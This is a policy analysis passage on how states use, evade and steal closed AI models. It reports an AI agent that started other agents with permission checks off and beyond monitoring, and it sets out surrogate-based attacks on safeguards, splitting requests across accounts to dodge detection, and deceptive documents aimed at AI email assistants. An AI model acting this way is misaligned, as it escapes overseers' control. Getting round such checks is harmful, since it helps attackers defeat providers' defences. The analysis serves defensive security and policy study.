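The cases that providers catch are also unusual. GTG-1002 attracted attention by working constantly and at high speed, but a spy who asks Claude a few questions a week may never be noticed. Anthropic says it picked its 2026 cases because they were notable and new, so they do not represent misuse in general. It found one of them, a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, only after a tip from outside investigators. In another case, a lone activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model. A state could do the same,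 and because the requests would appear to come from the key's rightful owner, the provider might never learn that a government was using its model.

The evidence on DeepSeek and Qwen is also lopsided, because SCSP can find a military researcher's published paper but not an intelligence service's private use of Qwen. Still, the two sets of evidence show that state-linked users work with both closed and open-weight models, which is enough to refute the claim that closed models are irrelevant to every state.

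### Strength against secrecy

A state that uses a closed model has to show the provider what it is doing. GTG-1002 had Claude sort stolen data by its intelligence value, which meant passing that data through an American company's model. Anthropic learned which organisations GTG-20006 was interested in and the name of its malware, and published a nickname used by one of the group's operators. Anthropic also learned that a member of GTG-10007 was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. Intelligence services normally try hard to keep such information from foreign countries.

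Whether a closed model is worth the exposure depends on the target. Suppose a state has a 50% chance of breaking into a ministry with a closed model and a 30% chance with its surrogate. It also expects a 40% chance that the provider will notice, which would be a loss equal to half the value of a successful break-in. The expected loss from exposure then cancels the closed model's 20-point advantage, so the state has no reason to prefer either. Against a harder target, where the surrogate succeeds only 10% of the time, the closed model is clearly better. Against a badly defended company, where the surrogate does nearly as well, the state would do better to use the surrogate and keep its work private.

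This may be why Russian hackers appear in both kinds of evidence. A careful service could also split a single operation, asking a closed model for help with harmless-looking code and giving the names of targets and the stolen files only to its surrogate. The provider would still have a record, but it would be much harder to interpret.

### What providers gain, and whether stricter controls would end it

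The information behind a ban may be more useful than the ban itself. Anthropic found targets in GTG-20006's planning as well as in its live attacks, so some targets could in principle be warned before they were attacked. Anthropic also published technical details that other organisations can use to look for the same intruders.

Such records also help show who is responsible. Anthropic says investigators can no longer infer from the quality of an attack that a government is behind it, because a lone activist with a good model can now run a campaign that once took a skilled team. The account, the working hours and the questions asked are therefore more useful clues now.

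A state that moved to a surrogate would deprive defenders of these clues, mainly those about its planning, but the attack itself would still leave traces on the victims' computers. Microsoft had described part of GTG-20006's campaign in July 2026, two months before Anthropic published its account.

Stricter controls would probably push some states towards surrogates sooner, although nobody has published a test of this. Filters make an attack using the closed model less likely to succeed, and better monitoring makes exposure more likely, so both make the surrogate more attractive. Surrogates have also improved. In September 2025, GTG-1002 chose Claude and got past Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers to use it. A year later, a similar group could have downloaded GLM-5.3, which came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. The group could have compared it with a public Claude model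 whose filters block most requests to build exploits.

Relaxing the filters so that providers can keep monitoring spies would be a mistake, because the state would certainly get the stronger model, while the provider would only have some chance of noticing. A state that switches to a weaker model at least loses some ability, and it may come back for the targets that the weaker model can't handle.

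## Surrogates used to find weaknesses in the closed model

A state can use a surrogate that is too weak to replace a closed model to look for flaws that the closed model probably shares. It might use those flaws to get help that the closed model normally refuses to give, or to mislead someone else's system that runs on the closed model, such as an assistant that reads a ministry's email. A state with an equally good model of its own has little need for the closed model's help, but it may still want to mislead the ministry's assistant.

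### Why models share mistakes

Models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, even if nobody copied one from the other. Suppose two companies train models to tell wolves from dogs, and most of the wolves in both sets of photos are standing in snow. Both models may learn to treat snow as a sign of a wolf and mistake a husky in the snow for one. Someone who has only one of the models can find a photo that fools it and expect the same photo to fool the other. Researchers call this transferability. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reports that the boundaries different models draw between categories often overlap.

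Language models share many ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often, even if they came from different companies. In a larger set of 349 models, agreement was about eight percentage points higher if two models shared a base architecture, and about seven points higher if they came from the same company.

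Errors in the answer key might explain some of this, because models that all gave the right answer would all be marked wrong. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

If models share weaknesses the way they share wrong answers, open-weight models will become better surrogates as they catch up with closed ones. A company that publishes a small model alongside its closed one may also be giving attackers a better surrogate than a rival's model would be. But neither study tested safeguards, which each company trains in its own way. Weaknesses in language models' safeguards sometimes carry over from one model to another, but so unreliably that an attacker still has to test on the closed model.

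### Two experiments from 2016

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that an outsider could easily copy a simple model. They trained four models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, which hosted models for customers, and then copied each one from its answers. Each copy took between 650 and 4,013 requests and at most 35 minutes, and agreed with the original on every input they tested. Only one of the four models worked with images, which showed handwritten digits, and the others used data such as credit records and survey answers.

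The services returned a probability $p$ with each answer, which for some models turned copying into a matter of solving equations. A logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, multiplies each of its $d$ inputs by a weight and adds a constant $b$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

Each request gives one equation, so $d+1$ suitable requests are enough to find all the weights and the constant. Copying still worked without the probabilities, but it took up to 100 times as many requests. The researchers also copied a small neural network with 2,225 unknown numbers almost perfectly, using 11,125 requests. At that rate of five requests per number, copying a model the size of Kimi K3 would take 14 trillion requests.

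Tramèr and colleagues called copying a possible "stepping stone to evasion", because someone with a copy of a spam filter, for example, can privately test which messages it lets through. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues showed that the copy doesn't have to be good. Their main target was a model they had trained to read handwritten digits, using their own account at a company called MetaMind. They could see only the model's answers, without probabilities.

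The researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, generated variations of them, and trained a surrogate on the labels MetaMind's model gave to 6,400 images. The surrogate classified 67% of ordinary test digits correctly, compared with about 95% for MetaMind's model. The researchers then altered test images to mislead the surrogate while keeping the digits recognisable to people, and MetaMind's model misclassified 79% of them. With a somewhat better surrogate, which started from 150 standard test images, this rose to 84%. In similar tests using 800 requests each, models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96% and 89% of the altered images.

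The researchers also tested adversarial training, a defence in which the developer includes altered images in the training data. They could not do this properly on Google's service, so they used a digit-reading model on their own machine. The table shows the percentage of altered images that this model misread. The size of an alteration is the change in a pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1.

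| Alteration in training | Alteration in the attack | Prepared using the target's own weights | Prepared on a stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.1 | 38.5 |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.3 | 71.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.6 | 10.3 |

Having the target's weights helped the attacker in only one of the four tests. In the first two, training had hidden the model's weaknesses from the researchers' simple method without removing them, so the method worked better on a stand-in. An attacker with the weights could also build a stand-in, so having them can't be a disadvantage. But in the third row, good training protected the model against an attack of the expected size whether or not the attacker had the weights.

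These were small models that sorted pictures into ten categories. The results show that keeping weights secret doesn't necessarily hide a model's flaws, but the percentages are weak evidence about modern language models.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and secret weights

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Only the key, which the users can change, has to stay secret. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding a design can make its flaws harder to find, but they object to making secrecy the main protection because it can give the owner a false sense of security.

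Kerckhoffs's principle applies to only one of the reasons for keeping weights closed. A company is relying on obscurity if it expects private weights to stop attackers from finding gaps in the model's refusals. The principle doesn't apply when a company keeps its weights private so that others can't run the model, because the weights are then the thing it wants to protect.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two conditions for a secret that a defence can reasonably depend on. The defender must be able to replace it easily, and an outsider must not be able to extract it by sending requests. An encryption key can meet both. A model's weights fail the first, because replacing them means training another model. They come closer to meeting the second, since researchers have recovered only the final layer of a few models through an API. But an attacker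 looking for flaws may not need the weights if distillation produces a similar enough surrogate.

A developer should design its defences as if a state already had the model's weights, but should still keep them private. Cryptographers can follow Kerckhoffs's principle because they know how to make ciphers that stay secure when the enemy knows the design, but someone who has a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Publishing the weights would let outsiders find flaws, but the developer couldn't repair copies that people had already downloaded.

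### What the stand-in leaves out

An attacker with a surrogate can study a similar model, but not the rest of the closed service. For example, Anthropic hasn't published the classifiers around Claude Fable 5, so a request that the surrogate answers may still trigger one. The attacker also can't tell in advance what will make the provider link two accounts or ban them. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) notes that developers combine such safeguards to limit the damage when one fails.

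Several safeguards give less protection if they all fail on the same requests. Kim and colleagues found that language models grading other models' answers tended to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves. A filter built from a language model could likewise fail on the same requests as the model it guards, so adding more such filters might not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the models was right on 98.4%. Providers probably gain more by adding checks of a different kind, such as checks on an account's payment method and number of requests.

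A surrogate also goes out of date when the provider changes its filters or replaces the model, and the attacker discovers this only by trying the closed model again. But if a weakness comes from data that every developer uses, the new model may have it too.

### When the attacker has to test on the real model

An attacker eventually has to try its findings on the closed model, and the provider can then notice. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built a detector for attackers who search for errors by sending an image classifier many slightly different pictures. The detector stores each account's recent pictures and compares each new one with them. If too many are alike, the provider closes the account. They set the threshold so that it would flag about 0.1% of ordinary pictures, and judged the defence by how many accounts an attacker would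 have to open before succeeding.

The detector is useless against an attacker who has the weights and, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, it misses an attack prepared entirely on a stand-in. Building the stand-in can be detectable, though, because Papernot's method sends the target many similar pictures. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) notes that researchers have proposed similar detectors for this kind of copying. A state that uses a downloaded open-weight model as its stand-in also avoids this risk of detection.

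A stand-in therefore hides the search for a weakness much better than it hides the use of one. If the provider has a probability $q$ of flagging each suspicious request, independently of the others, its chance of flagging at least one of $n$ requests is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

Suppose $q$ is 2%. An attacker who needs 1,000 attempts on the closed model is almost certain to set off an alarm. If practice on a stand-in reduces this to ten attempts, the chance of an alarm falls to 18%. But if the attacker then uses the weakness 200 times, those uses have a 98% chance of setting one off.

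The attacker can spread those requests over many accounts. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that this defeats detectors that check each account separately, and that harmless series of pictures, such as stills from a security camera, can cause false alarms. Detection is even harder with text, because people can ask for the same thing in very different words. But even if a ban removes only one of the attacker's accounts, the provider may learn from a single flagged request which weakness to fix for every account.

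Monitoring helps less when a state is trying to mislead someone else's system. If the state sends a deceptive document to a ministry that uses an AI email assistant, the document reaches the provider through the ministry's own account. The provider's filters can still examine the document, but there is no attacker's account to ban.

It is unclear how often attackers use stand-ins. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that the detector could not classify with confidence, researchers found 100 that someone had altered to evade it. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping or blurring images, with no sign of the mathematical methods that researchers use. NIST also mentions researchers who got past a commercial email filter by training a stand-in for it, but says this did not lead to real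 attacks. An intelligence service that tested attacks against a stand-in on its own computers would be much harder to observe than these phishers.

### How much the secrecy adds

According to the International AI Safety Report update, tests in 2025 showed that sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts. Any state can make ten attempts without having the weights, so keeping them secret does little to stop a state from getting past safeguards that weak. If the safeguards are stronger, a state without the weights has to practise on an imperfect surrogate and do its final tests on the closed model, where the provider may notice. A well-resourced state loses some time and some accounts this way, and the provider may fix a weakness it has found.

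The provider's control of the servers protects the model more than the secrecy of the weights does, because every request has to pass the provider's filters and leaves a record. A state that stole the weights could run the model without those filters or records. It could also use its exact copy to develop inputs that mislead other people's systems, although those inputs would still have to get past the filters around those systems.

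## Theft of the weights

As of early December 2026, no theft of a leading closed model's weights was publicly known, but Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly both lacked security strong enough to stop a capable state.

### What a thief gets

Whoever steals the weights gets the whole model, including abilities that a distiller would not have known to ask about. The thief needs enough chips to run the model but doesn't have to train it.

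Thieves can also take models that no customer has ever used. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it did not intend to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test made from research problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Outsiders can't distil such a model because they can't send it requests. They also can't distil the unreleased models that found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, but someone who stole one of those models could probably get it to find the weaknesses again.

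A stolen model is also more useful than an API for training other models. Its holder can see the full probabilities and the complete reasoning, and no filter blocks the questions. A state that found the model too expensive to run widely could use it to train a smaller one.

### What the thief still lacks

A stolen model doesn't improve after the theft, and rivals eventually catch up with it. Chinese developers were projected to match Mythos Preview 9 to 11 months after its announcement, so stealing it on the day of the announcement would have gained China less than a year. To stay level with the American companies, China would have to steal each new model.

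A state that stole a model's weights would still need a great many chips to build the next model itself, as well as the developer's research methods, which are not in the weights. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a leading model and that Huawei could supply only 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. But if each copy of a stolen model took 40 chips, 16,000 chips could run 400 copies, which is too few to serve a country's businesses but plenty for a team of hackers.

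Theft is therefore most useful to a state like North Korea, which is good at hacking and bad at building models.

### RAND's routes of attack and security levels

The RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the attacker categories OC1 to OC5, identified 38 ways to obtain a model's weights. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* notes that these fall into nine categories. Four are forms of hacking: running unauthorised code, using someone else's credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing the main security system. Two more are attacks specific to AI systems and attacks that start from access to the developer's data or networks. The last three are physical break-ins, tampering with equipment or software before it reaches the developer, and recruiting or coercing people who work there.

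Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* estimates how feasible each route would be for each category of attacker. It also defines five security levels, which correspond to the attacker categories.

| Security level | What it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) |
| SL2 | Individual professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) |
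| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations (OC4) |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) |

Even for SL5, RAND says only that such a system could plausibly stop these operations. According to Blockchain News, RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" in 2024 and thought developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach it.

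Much of the work of securing weights is physical, which makes it harder. TIME's *Exclusive Report* describes a 2025 study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone visited a large American data centre with former special forces soldiers and concluded that all the leading data centres were open to Chinese espionage. It warned that companies might be unable to add enough security to dozens of sites after building them. Many important components also come mostly or only from China, which gives Chinese intelligence a chance to tamper with them. Arnold (2025) adds in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while AI models improve within months.

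### Progress towards the top level

The Security Level 5 Task Force, which brings together AI companies, chip suppliers, data centre operators and national security officials, has since written a first standard for SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) starts with the facilities, hardware and staff that companies have to plan years ahead. Its 43 controls build on an existing US government catalogue of security measures, and it aims for companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. One control physically limits how much data can leave the place where the weights are kept, so that a thief can't send them out even after defeating every other defence. No company has yet announced a site that meets the standard.

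In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach that level sooner. One of Nevo's reasons is that AI models will increasingly help attackers, including those with fewer resources than a state.

Anthropic has tightened its security faster since its own models became good at hacking. In April 2026 its security team decided that its Mythos model was "capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers", according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

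In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay, since he estimated that American models were six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. But a theft would eliminate that lead until the next model was ready.

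### What developers say about states

Anthropic's security standard for its best models, ASL-3, covers criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but it does not promise to stop the most capable states. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report treats nation-state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) as "explicitly out of scope", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic says no leading developer can stop such states.

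The standard also doesn't cover theft by some employees. Until May 2025 it excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but Anthropic then widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. This is a large gap, because a government that can't break into a company's network may be able to bribe or threaten someone who works there.

When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it said that some protections against states, such as preventing them from misusing its models, would probably be "difficult or impossible" for one company to achieve (Anthropic). It now has research projects that aim for "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers" (August report, quoted in Mowshowitz).

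In December the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or slightly below. The ratings come from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify them, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But they are consistent with what Anthropic says about itself. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, as saying on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". OpenAI replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

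A company at SL3 would need to move up two levels to defend against China's best hackers, and one level to defend against routine state operations, which are far more common.

### Breaches on record

No known breach at OpenAI or Anthropic involved the theft of weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

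In April 2026 contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key and used Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and closed the route within a day, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This may be the same incident as the Discord group's use of the model that month. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reported that the group asked for simple things like websites and avoided questions about hacking so that Anthropic wouldn't notice.

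Officials and data centre operators told Gladstone that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data centre. Gladstone's report does not name the company or say whether the stolen material included weights.

ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* notes that the Financial Times report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models. Amodei also said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay in training, though a company could have missed a theft.

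Anthropic's August report gives some reason to doubt that the company would notice a theft. An employee's AI agent, working on a cluster with very sensitive resources, started other agents with their permission checks turned off. No monitoring covered them, and Anthropic found out only because one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Quietly copying files would not have alerted Anthropic in that way, though limits on outgoing data might have stopped it.

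### How easy theft would be

Zuckerberg was roughly right that a model fits on a thumb drive. Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight, which fits on a portable disk, and compression could halve that. The hard part of stealing the weights is reaching a machine that can read them and getting the data out.

An ordinary connection of one gigabit per second could send 2.8 terabytes of weights in about six hours. But a server that runs a language model mostly needs to send text. If it writes 10,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each, it sends 40 kilobytes a second. If the provider capped the server at that rate, the theft would take more than two years, even if the thief used all of that capacity. A hundred such servers could send the weights in about eight days, but customers would get no answers in the meantime. If the thief hid the weights in 1% of the traffic from all hundred,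 the theft would again take more than two years. Real services also send images, files and other data, so their limits have to be higher.

Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing data. It also requires two people to approve access to the weights, allows only approved programs to run, and makes staff with privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour. The public version of the report leaves out caveats on six of the ten controls and doesn't identify which six, so outsiders can't tell how well the controls work.

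These measures make Zuckerberg's claim less true of a lone thief or a criminal gang than it was in 2024. They help less against a state, which can combine several methods, such as recruiting an engineer and tampering with the equipment that enforces the limits. Anthropic expects the problem to get harder because it keeps adding data centres run by companies with uneven security and because better models help attackers. The company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which suggests that attackers had many possible openings and that AI can do a lot to help close them.

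The behaviour of Chinese developers is some evidence that weights are not easy to steal. If Beijing had the weights of the best American models and shared them, Chinese companies would hardly need thousands of fraudulent accounts and probably wouldn't be months behind. But Beijing might not share them, since a company that released a copy of Claude could expose the theft. The lag is therefore only weak evidence that Chinese intelligence doesn't have the weights.

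### How security against one route affects the other

A state that can either steal a model or distil it will compare the value and cost of each option. Suppose the stolen model is worth $100 million to the state, and an imperfect distilled copy is worth $60 million. The costs below include the risk of failure.

| | Net gain from theft | Net gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Weak security on both routes | 100 − 30 = 70 | 60 − 10 = 50 |
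| Better protection for the weights | 100 − 60 = 40 | 60 − 10 = 50 |
| Better protection on both routes | 100 − 60 = 40 | 40 − 20 = 20 |

At first the state prefers theft. Once the company protects its weights better, distillation becomes the better choice, although it is no easier than before. The company still benefits, because the state ends up with an inferior copy and has to send requests that the company can see.

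Better defences against distillation then make theft the better choice again. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that closing off each legitimate way of extracting a model's abilities increases the incentive to steal the weights. In the example, the state is still worse off than at the start, since its best option now gains it 40 instead of 70. But if a company had blocked distillation and neglected the security of its weights, the state would still gain 70 from theft.

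A state cannot collect answers from a model that stays inside the company, such as Model 2. It has to steal the model or wait until someone else builds an equivalent, so the more a company holds back its best models, the more the security of their weights matters.
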